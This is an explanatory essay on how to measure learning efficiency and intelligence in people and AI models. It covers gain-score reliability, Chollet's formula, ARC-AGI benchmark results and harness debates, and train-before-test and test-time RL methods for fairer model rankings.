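Gain scores are more reliable when a lesson helps some pupils far more than others, because this changes the pupils' ranking and lowers the correlation between the two tests. In the first example, a correlation of 0.5 would raise the reliability of the difference to 0.8. Gain scores are least reliable when everyone improves by a similar amount, because there is then little real difference in learning to measure.

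Another problem is the ceiling effect. A pupil who starts at 90 out of 100 can gain at most 10 points, while one who starts at 50 can gain 50. Suppose the first rises to 95 and the second to 70. The second gained four times as many points, but the first gained half of what was available and the second 40 per cent. Neither way of comparing them is obviously right. Harder questions would give the first pupil more room to improve, but they might leave the second with a score near zero.

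Testers can avoid subtracting the first score from the last by using the final level or the amount of help the pupil needed, but both depend partly on what the pupil could do at the start. The choice of score also affects what a test can predict. In a three-year study of 78 children, *Predictive validity of dynamic testing and working memory* (2011) found that initial scores, gains and the level children maintained afterwards predicted different aspects of reading.

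### From pupils to models

The same arithmetic applies to gain scores for machines. If a model answers 70 per cent of 200 questions correctly, random variation in the choice of questions gives that score a standard error of about 3.2 points. The difference between two such scores on separate sets of questions has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a gain of 3 points after fine-tuning could easily be luck. A model that already scores 95 per cent also has little room to show what it has learned.

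Teaching also needs to be standardized, because a gain depends on the lesson as well as the learner. In the Swiss study, the instructor and the tablet covered the same material, but the instructor's pupils scored half a standard deviation higher afterwards than the tablet's. With models, testers can at least fix the examples and the computation exactly, and some researchers propose giving every model the same training before scoring it.

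Learning tests are easier to restart with AI systems than with people. A child cannot be returned to the state they were in before a lesson, which is why Büchli and colleagues needed three groups of children. A developer can save a model's parameters, fine-tune copies on different sets of examples, and compare them with the untouched original. The developer can also repeat the whole procedure and average the results. In the example with reliabilities of 0.9, averaging ten independent repetitions of each measurement would cut the chance variance of the difference from 0.2 to 0.02 and raise its reliability from 0.5 to about 0.91. However, averaging reduces only the errors that vary from run to run, so it would not correct for a wrong answer key.

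## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

Testers can compare how quickly classmates learn because classmates have had broadly similar lives. AI systems differ far more in their experience, since one may have trained on thousands of times as much relevant material as another. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its existing knowledge and new experience into new skills. Chollet published a set of puzzles with the paper to measure this. The best score on the latest successor to those puzzles rose from 0.5 per cent to 99.9 per cent within six months in 2026, but it is not obvious how much of that rise came from better learning.

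### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet's argument runs as follows.

1. With enough training data or enough built-in knowledge, developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a task they know in advance.
2. High skill at such a task therefore does not show how the system would handle tasks that nobody foresaw.
3. That depends on how efficiently the system turns its priors (the knowledge it starts with) and its experience into new skill.
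4. A measure of intelligence should therefore measure this efficiency.

Chess is his example of skill that comes from built-in knowledge. In the 1970s many researchers thought that a machine would need planning, learning and other general abilities to play well, because people use these abilities to play. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through possible moves, but the program was useful only for similar board games. Playing chess well shows that a person is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing the game, but it does not show this about a program whose engineers supplied the knowledge.

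Developers can also increase a system's skill by giving it more data. Chollet imagines a system that stores the right action for a vast number of situations and, in a new situation, copies the action stored for the most similar one. Given unlimited data, this system could master any video game with almost no ability to generalize. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

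Money cannot always buy skill, because developers cannot always get the data they need. Chollet himself cites a self-driving system for which 30 million training situations were not enough. Skill can still be some evidence of generality, since success on hundreds of varied tasks that the developers did not prepare for is much harder to buy than success at one game.

A more practical objection is that users need skill and have no reason to care how a system acquired it. Chollet agrees when the task is fixed and the score captures everything the user wants. A company that needs a chess program, for example, should choose the one that plays best. But he thinks skill is the wrong measure for systems that will face situations their makers did not plan for, such as household robots. Even so, a robot that learns slowly but has had enormous training may serve its owner better than a fast learner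 with little training, if the training covered what happens in the house. Efficiency matters most when conditions change after training ends.

### The formula

Chollet separates the system that learns from the skill it produces. A training algorithm that learns a game and outputs a game-playing program is the "intelligent system" in his terms, and the finished program has the skill. The situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through while learning make up a curriculum. For a chosen level of skill, the intelligence of the system is

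I = average over all tasks in the scope of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E)],

where the sum covers every curriculum C that brings the system up to the chosen level. Here θ is that level of skill, ω is the value the tester places on reaching it, and Pr(C) is the probability of the curriculum. A system that reaches the level in only half of its training runs therefore gets about half the credit.

The scope is the set of tasks that have some value to the tester and that the system can learn to the required level. Chollet thinks intelligence exists only relative to a scope, and that the useful scope for now is the tasks that matter to people. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale covering every computable environment.

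The other three quantities are generalization difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E). All three depend on S, the shortest program that does the task at the required level. H(S) is the length of S in bits, and H(S | X) is the number of further bits needed to produce S for someone who already has X. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts to learn the task:

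P = [H(S) − H(S | starting system)] / H(S).

Knowledge unrelated to the task adds almost nothing to P, so a system that contained an encyclopedia but no part of the solution would have a P close to zero.

Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives at each step of its training, added up and divided by H(S):

E = Σ [H(S | system at that step) − H(S | system at that step, new data)] / H(S).

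If a fast learner absorbs everything useful in ten steps, later repetition adds nothing to its total. When a slow learner fails to absorb the information, its total counts that information again each time it is repeated, so E can exceed 1.

Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when someone has both the starting system and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training:

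GD = H(S | shortest training solution, starting system) / H(S).

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty (GD) with points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if the number is above zero", but this rule fails if −0.1 also turns out to be "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15. The shortest summary of past data can therefore discard information needed for later cases, and GD measures how much the system needs beyond that summary.

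Chollet uses "potential" for the highest skill a system could reach on a task after the best possible curriculum, and he warns against tests that measure only potential. Dynamic tests for children usually fix the amount of teaching and measure the resulting skill, whereas Chollet's formula fixes the skill level and measures how much knowledge and experience the system needed to reach it.

### Equal skill, unequal efficiency

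Suppose two systems both score 80 per cent on a task every time they train. The shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and each system starts with 200 of those bits. The first is a quick learner that learns the remaining 800 from one exposure. The second needs six exposures, so its experience amounts to 4,800 bits. The generalization difficulty is 0.5 for both, and the value of the task is 1. A third system, a built-in expert, also scores 80 per cent, but its developers supplied 900 of the 1,000 bits.

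| System | Skill | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score on the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Slow learner | 80% | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Built-in expert | 80% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

The quick learner's score is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.40, five times the slow learner's, although both would score the same on a fixed test.

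The built-in expert does as badly as the slow learner, but for a different reason. Although its priors and experience add up to 1, the same as the quick learner's, its generalization difficulty cannot be above 0.1 because it started with all but 100 bits of the solution. Extra training data therefore lowers the score mainly by raising E, while built-in knowledge lowers it mainly by reducing GD.

### Can anyone calculate it?

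Nobody can compute these scores for a real system, because H, like the K in Legg and Hutter's formula, is uncomputable. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of H. The scores also depend on the programming language in which the tester measures length. Changing the language changes H only by a constant, as Chollet writes, but the formula uses ratios, and adding a constant to both parts of a ratio can change it greatly. In Gurevich's example, a 100-bit solution with 1 bit missing has a generalization difficulty of 0.01, which rises to nearly 1 in a language where every program is a million bits longer.

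A million bits is extreme, but a modest change can also alter a comparison. If a new language adds 500 bits to every length in the example above, the quick learner scores 0.80, the slow learner 0.16 and the built-in expert 0.48. The expert, which was level with the slow learner, now scores three times as much. Gurevich accepts that testers could agree on one language, but they still could not compute H. He concludes that Chollet uses the mathematics as inspiration, not as a foundation. That seems right, and the informal argument about buying skill doesn't depend on the mathematics.

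P is hard to measure for a model trained on much of the internet. A tester would need to know how much of the solution the model's billions of parameters already contain, and the training text may have included the task itself. Chollet accepts that measuring prior knowledge in full is generally impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on tests that list the knowledge they assume.

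It is also unclear whether pre-training counts as prior or as experience. In Chollet's formal setup, a system begins each task with only its built-in priors. If the system is the finished language model, everything it learned in pre-training is a prior. If the system is the untrained network together with its training algorithm, pre-training is experience. Suppose the built-in expert got its 900 bits from pre-training and learned them on first exposure. Counting them as experience leaves P + E at 1, but the system now starts empty, so the generalization difficulty could be as high as the quick learner's 0.5. At that value, the same model would score 0.40 instead of 0.08.

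Pre-training can reasonably count as either a prior or experience, depending on the purpose. Someone choosing a finished model to adapt should treat it as a prior, because it is already done and the model comes with its benefits, but a comparison of methods for building models should count it as experience, because each method has to include it. Comparisons with people involve the same choice, since an adult attempting a puzzle draws on both evolved abilities and decades of experience.

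### Rival definitions

Chollet presents his definition of intelligence as a useful one, not the only true one. Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Under both definitions, a program with a fixed response to everything has no intelligence. Wang's definition also includes working with too little time and computing power. Chollet discusses efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk, but leaves all four out of his formula. A system that needed very few examples but a month of computation for each would score well on his formula and poorly by Wang's standard.

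In *Defining intelligence* (2024), Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai define intelligence, in people and in machines, as the maximal capacity to achieve new goals successfully. They argue that training a system on material like the test should be expected to produce "artificial achievement" or expertise rather than intelligence. Similarly, a pupil who has rehearsed the exam questions may get full marks without reasoning about any of them. Applying their definition requires no measure of priors or experience, only a goal that is new to the system. But novelty is a matter of degree for a model trained on trillions of tokens, so a tester still has to ask how similar the training material was to the test.

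Wang, adapting criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, has also proposed that a good definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for science and simple. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies these criteria to six definitions, including adaptation and learning efficiency, and prefers one based on the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked Gurevich a more basic question about Chollet's model: "what real world phenomenon does it correspond to?" Chollet could reply that it corresponds to how fast people and machines pick up new tasks. That is worth measuring, though it may be only part of what people mean by intelligence.

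Whether a system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI) can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under definitions based on performance, but not under those based on acquiring skills. He concludes that the rival measures are different quantities rather than competing estimates of the same one.

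### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet's 2019 puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, avoid the formula's practical problems because their design controls priors and experience. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and draw the result exactly. In one puzzle the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and in another it is to find the shape that appears most often.

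All test-takers get the same few examples, which limits how much experience they can gain within each puzzle. To limit the advantage of prior knowledge, the puzzles use no words or pictures of real things. They assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as small numbers, basic geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things act towards goals. Every puzzle is different, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 private so that developers could not solve them in advance.

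He listed several weaknesses himself. The puzzles come with no measure of their generalization difficulty, and nobody had shown that success on them predicts success at anything else. There might be shortcuts to solving them. Psychologists are still unsure exactly what knowledge people are born with. The scoring was also all or nothing. He suggested instead letting the test-taker keep asking for new examples and scoring how much feedback it needed before it could answer reliably.

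Progress was slow for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition score was 53.5 per cent, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests. The breakthrough that year was to train the model further while it took the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering, also did far better than models that answered directly.

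ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the originals. That year's competition winner, a team from NVIDIA, scored 24.03 per cent with a small model trained on artificial puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) also gives results for commercial systems. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a puzzle, and a system from the company Poetiq scored 54 per cent at $30 a puzzle by having Gemini 3 Pro revise its solutions repeatedly.

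By then the foundation suspected that developers' training data included many similar puzzles, intentionally or not. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation noticed that the model's reasoning matched numbers in the grids to the right colours (3 to green and 6 to magenta), although the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI material, though it does not show how much that helped. A system trained on millions of similar puzzles would resemble the built-in expert in the example, with high skill, high priors and little need to generalize.

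### Scoring actions in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few controls, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has several levels, which combine the rules in increasingly difficult ways. There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for the competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and use mostly different rules. Because the foundation doesn't release them, outside researchers can use only the public set, as *Schema* (2026) did when testing agents that learn a game by writing a program to model it.

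The score depends on how many actions a player takes, including exploratory ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous competition, equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning. For each level, the foundation divides the human's number of actions by the AI's and squares the result. If the human took 10 actions and the AI took 100, the AI scores 1 per cent for the level. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the human.

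Suppose a game has five levels and the human baseline is 10 actions for each. An AI completes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions and then gets stuck. Its scores for those levels are 1, 1/4 and 1/16. The levels are weighted 1 to 5, so its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/16) / 15, or about 11 per cent, although it completed 60 per cent of the levels.

The human figures come from members of the public who played at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. So the claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, which excludes anyone who got stuck.

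Unlike Chollet's formula, the score measures only experience, and only roughly. It relies on the novelty of the games to keep priors low, and it has no term for generalization difficulty. It also doesn't count calculations between moves as actions. This suits Chollet's interest in how much information a learner needs, but it means a player who plans for an hour before each move can outscore one who learns by trial and error in a few minutes.

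### The scores of 2026

All scores in this table are for the semi-private games. A harness is the software that passes information between the model and the game.

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
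| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from the foundation's revised paper from April, in which Opus 4.6 had the best score of the four models at release. The two September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that the run on the standard harness cost about $26,000 and the run on the adapter about $19,000.

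The standard harness is deliberately simple and works the same way for every company's models. It keeps any notes the model writes from one move to the next, but not the model's private reasoning. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It also keeps the private reasoning between moves, and it summarizes the conversation when it gets too long.

### Help from the software

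In July, OpenAI's Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders criticized the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). They reported that it discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. They estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

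The foundation had defended a plain harness, arguing that a general intelligence should not need outside help with a new task. In the foundation's early trials, Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent alone on a variant of one public game and 97.1 per cent with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built while studying three other public games. On another game it scored 0 per cent with and without that harness. The first result shows a large latent capability, though people had supplied some of the strategy.

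OpenAI's settings are a different kind of help, because they contain no strategy for these games and OpenAI also uses them in its ordinary products. A test of learning that repeatedly erases what the learner has worked out will underestimate its ability to learn. But letting each company bring its own memory system makes it harder to tell why two models' scores differ. The foundation now publishes results for both harnesses, which seems the best solution.

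An article on the technology news site TNW, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, was more critical. It points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", well above its best score on the standard harness. Many reports, including TNW's own, had exaggerated the difference between the models by comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent on the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the standard harness.

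TNW's headline exaggerates in the opposite direction. On the standard harness, Astra scored 55 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. When the software kept the models' reasoning and summarized old material, Sol scored only 38.3 per cent on the easier public games, while Astra nearly completed the semi-private ones. The software therefore explains much of the difference between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, but very little of the rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent.

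### Training for the format, or learning?

Training aimed at the format could explain some of the rest. The semi-private games have their own rules, but they share the grid, colours and controls of 25 public games. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train on them, and the foundation's paper warns of this. Astra's scores cannot show whether its developer did so. The games' novelty protects against memorized solutions, but less against habits that help with every game of this type, such as trying each control once and writing down what changed.

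Other evidence suggests that weak learning was not the only cause of the low scores in March. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, though its preview version had scored only 0.40 per cent on the official test. On the text versions, people also lost the efficiency advantage they have on the originals. The comparison is crude, because the public games are easier than the semi-private ones and the text versions leave out some of their spatial logic. Still, it suggests that the official test partly measured how well models handle large grids, so some of the later rise in scores may reflect better handling of grids rather than faster learning of rules.

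This is relevant to the objection that the puzzles measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that his hopes for ARC could fail as earlier hopes for chess had, especially if the puzzles turned out to have shortcuts. Researchers could check this by testing whether systems that do well on ARC-AGI also learn other new tasks quickly. He proposed a test of this kind, in which an independent examiner would write new variants of a game that a system had mastered, keep them secret from its developers, and measure how much experience the system needed to reach a set level on each. If Astra learned unfamiliar games in other formats as quickly as it learned these, training for the format would be a poor explanation of its score.

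The best evidence for real learning is how Astra played. On the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. In its own compact shorthand, it noted the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the steps it planned. These notes describe the particular game being played, so they would be hard to explain if the model were recalling stored solutions. However, they do not show how much the model had already practised on similar games.

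ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now says that once leading models understand a game's rules, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It regards Astra as meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games have fixed goals and fully predictable rules, unlike most of the real world.

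Measuring efficiency in actions also leaves out cost. Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. This difference is irrelevant under Chollet's formula, but it counts against Astra under Wang's definition, which requires an intelligent system to manage with limited resources.

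## Letting every system learn before it is scored

A model can outscore a better one on a fixed test because its training contained more practice at that kind of test. One remedy is to give every model the same further training on the task before scoring it. When researchers did this with several dozen language models, newer models lost most of their apparent lead on two well-known tests, and rankings from different tests agreed much more closely. The rankings agreed far less among models of similar size, which are the hardest to choose between.

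### Unequal preparation

Suppose two models have learned the same facts about geography, but one was trained on text that included thousands of multiple-choice questions and the other almost entirely on ordinary prose. The first will probably do better on a multiple-choice geography test.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this preparation training on the test task. Developers do it when they add instructions and question templates to pre-training. They may also do it indirectly, by trying several mixtures of text and keeping the one that scores best on benchmarks (published fixed tests). Training on the test data is different, because there the actual questions leak into the training text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, and a user who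 wants quiz answers benefits from it. But it makes scores a poor guide to which model would be better once both had been prepared.

They tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. MMLU tests knowledge with four-option questions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems that take several steps. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such practices in late 2023. Models also differ in how much computation went into pre-training, so the team estimated this as 6 × parameters × training tokens, called it C, and fitted the equation

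accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here r is the score from random guessing, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and α is how steeply accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation, which was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models had no statistically significant lead on either benchmark. Many of the older models had risen more than ten points from the level of guessing, while the newer ones had gained comparatively little.

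The lack of a significant lead is more conclusive for MMLU than for GSM8K. In a related analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the remaining lead at −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 points on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). These estimates rule out a remaining lead of much more than a point on MMLU, but a lead of about 6 points on GSM8K is still possible.

To check the explanation, the team fine-tuned copies of only the older models. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had outscored the older ones. When the team fine-tuned both the copies and the originals further, the difference disappeared. Extra training on the task can therefore create a lead as large as the newer models had, and equal training can remove it.

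Changing the question format gave more direct evidence of what the newer models had learned. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions, normally do not show the model a list of options. The scoring program checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this method. When the team rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. When the team scored MMLU by the continuation method, the newer models' lead on it disappeared. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not clearly know more. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the lead, since a memorized answer should help in either format.

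Equal training shrank the newer models' lead on each of five harder benchmarks, but the lead remained significant on MMLU Pro, where it fell by 19 per cent, and on the hardest MATH problems, where it fell by 33 per cent. The team suspected that the practice material was a poor match for MMLU Pro, because most of its questions had four options and those in MMLU Pro have ten. Removing six wrong options from each MMLU Pro question cut the remaining lead from 2.4 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. The mismatch explains at most part of the difference, and newer models may also have been somewhat better at hard questions.

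Giving every model the same preparation moved each one by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and moved one by 21. It also reduced the measured progress since November 2023, defined as better scores for the same computation, to about a sixth of what it had appeared to be. The newest models in the comparison date from mid-2024, so these figures do not show how much of the progress since then comes from differences in preparation.

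Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which lies 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organizers did not ban such training, and athletes everywhere took it up.

### Train-before-test

In July 2025 the Tübingen group released a general procedure based on this correction, and presented it at a conference the following year. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) uses the procedure to measure what the group calls model potential. They tested 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks covering language, common sense, general questions, science, mathematics and medicine. For each benchmark they did the following.

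1. They took separate sets of questions for training, validation and testing, with at most 50,000, 1,000 and 10,000 questions respectively.
2. They trained each model for five passes through the training questions. They did this three times from the same starting point, with a different learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the parameters) each time.
3. They scored the resulting versions on the validation questions and kept the best.
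4. They scored that version on the test questions, with no solved examples in the prompt.
5. They ranked the 61 models by their test scores.

They then started again from the original models for each remaining benchmark, ending with 61 × 24 = 1,464 fine-tuned models. Choosing the best version on separate validation questions matters because choosing it on the test questions would reward lucky runs. To save memory, they used LoRA with grids of width 8. Every model trained on the same examples for the same number of passes, but larger models had more adjustable parameters because their grids are longer.

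They compared the rankings from two benchmarks using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of models that both benchmarks rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models make six pairs. If the benchmarks differ only in the order of the top two models, τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

Before fine-tuning, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning, the average τ was 0.76, or 88 per cent, so equal training halved the disagreements. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest change was for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, whose average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

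Before fine-tuning, even benchmarks for the same subject often ranked models differently. The rankings from the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, had a τ of 0.55 before fine-tuning and 0.84 after. Before fine-tuning, then, a developer who wanted a model for mathematics could not avoid conflicting rankings by looking only at mathematics tests.

### Is there a general factor of potential?

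Zhang and colleagues looked for a single factor underlying benchmark scores, one number per model that would predict its score on every benchmark. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This combination accounted for 70 per cent of the variation before fine-tuning and 86 per cent after. Among the Qwen models alone, the figure rose from 74 to 93 per cent. Models with more pre-training computation scored higher on this factor. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single factor dominates model potential, and that much of the variety in scores before fine-tuning comes from differences in exposure to the tasks.

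The size of this factor depends heavily on which models they compared. Among the models whose amount of pre-training is public, the largest run used more than 5,000 times as much computation as the smallest. Running, jumping and lifting would also have a strong common factor among people aged 2 to 20, because all three improve with age, but a much weaker one among twenty-year-olds. Zhang and colleagues report a comparison of this kind, with the models grouped by size.

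| Parameters | Average τ before fine-tuning | Average τ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Fine-tuning increased agreement in every group, so the benefit doesn't come only from comparing models of different sizes. But among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks still ranked a pair in the same order only 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Zhang and colleagues expected lower agreement within groups, because pre-training computation is the main difference between models. Random error also has more influence when the models' true scores are close. Still, larger models cost more to run, so buyers usually have a limit on size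 and will often be choosing within one of these groups. A good result on one benchmark is then weak evidence of which model would do best on another, even after fine-tuning.

The results are therefore good evidence that larger and longer-trained models have more potential across many tasks. They are much weaker evidence for a general factor that would distinguish between two models with similar pre-training, the way a general factor of intelligence is supposed to distinguish between people of the same age.

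### Alignment by reinforcement learning

Train-before-test needs training questions that resemble the test. Some benchmarks, including the AIME mathematics competition, have no official training set, and MMLU's is mostly reading comprehension although the test is about knowledge. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (March 2026), Wang and Heckel proposed a two-stage version that uses the test questions themselves but almost none of the answers.

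The first stage trains the model with RLVR on a single question with a known answer. This mainly teaches it what the task is and how to present an answer.

The second stage uses the test questions without their answers. The model answers each question 32 times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. Suppose the model answers "18" 14 times and "20" 10 times, and its other answers vary. Training then makes "18" more probable. If the right answer is "20", the model gets worse at this question. The method works when the most common answer is right more often than a single answer is. This is often true in mathematics because wrong answers tend to differ from one another.

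Both stages can be necessary. Wang and Heckel used only the second to train a small Qwen model on a medical benchmark, where it had to choose between four diagnoses. The model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93 per cent of its responses. Nearly every response matched the majority and earned the reward, but accuracy was 25 per cent, the same as guessing.

With both stages, the correlation between rankings on GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91. GSM8K answers are numbers and MathQA answers are option letters, so differences in how well systems handled these formats may have caused much of the original disagreement. Rankings on GSM8K and a variant in the same format were already similar and stayed so.

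Training on the test questions, even without the answers, could inflate a model's scores. To check this, Wang and Heckel trained models on 250 of the 500 questions in the mathematics benchmark MATH500 and tested them on the other 250. Accuracy on the two halves was almost the same, which suggests that the models had learned how to do the task rather than the particular questions.

### Why supervised fine-tuning is unstable for reasoning

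Wang and Heckel also argue that supervised fine-tuning gives unreliable comparisons on reasoning tasks, because the result depends on whose worked solutions the model imitates. They fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections. Its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Accuracy varied by less than 1 point under their own method when they changed the single example in the first stage.

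This experiment shows that scores are unstable, but it doesn't measure rankings. If a poor collection lowered every model's score by 16 points, the ranking would stay the same; it would change only if some models lost more points than others. Such uneven losses are likely, since a collection may suit a model whose earlier training used similar solutions, but showing them would require testing several models. The comparison also favours the new method, because replacing an entire training set is a bigger change than replacing one example.

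Wang and Heckel then applied their method to models that developers had already trained for reasoning, and to their base models. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-Math reportedly led their base model by an average of about 27 points. That lead almost disappeared after all of these models had gone through both stages. Versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model's solutions, kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel infer that many reported gains in reasoning reflect familiarity with the task.

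In one example, a Llama base model's score on MATH500 rose from 0.6 to 40.5 per cent after reinforcement learning, while the score of a version already trained that way fell from 50.0 to 46.3. The gap shrank from 49.4 points to about 5.8, mainly because the base model improved. But the starting scores came from other researchers' papers, and different test conditions may explain why the already trained version seemed to get worse. The comparison shows that the base model had the potential to nearly catch up with little outside information, although it reasoned less well beforehand under ordinary conditions.

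The method takes less time than supervised fine-tuning. For one small model on GSM8K, an ordinary evaluation took 19 minutes, the new method took 126 minutes, and supervised fine-tuning with evaluation took more than 10 hours. The method is unsuitable for programming tasks, because two correct programs can look different, so the most common output is not a dependable guide to correctness.

### Scoring the learning itself

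Train-before-test scores a model only after training, so two models that reach the same level get the same result even if one needed 500 examples and the other 50,000. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues argue in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* that tests of adaptive systems should also measure the learning process, including how fast a system learns, how well it retains what it has learned, how far old knowledge helps with new tasks, and how much new learning interferes with old. They also propose recording the time or other resources a system needs to reach a set level, such as 90 per cent.

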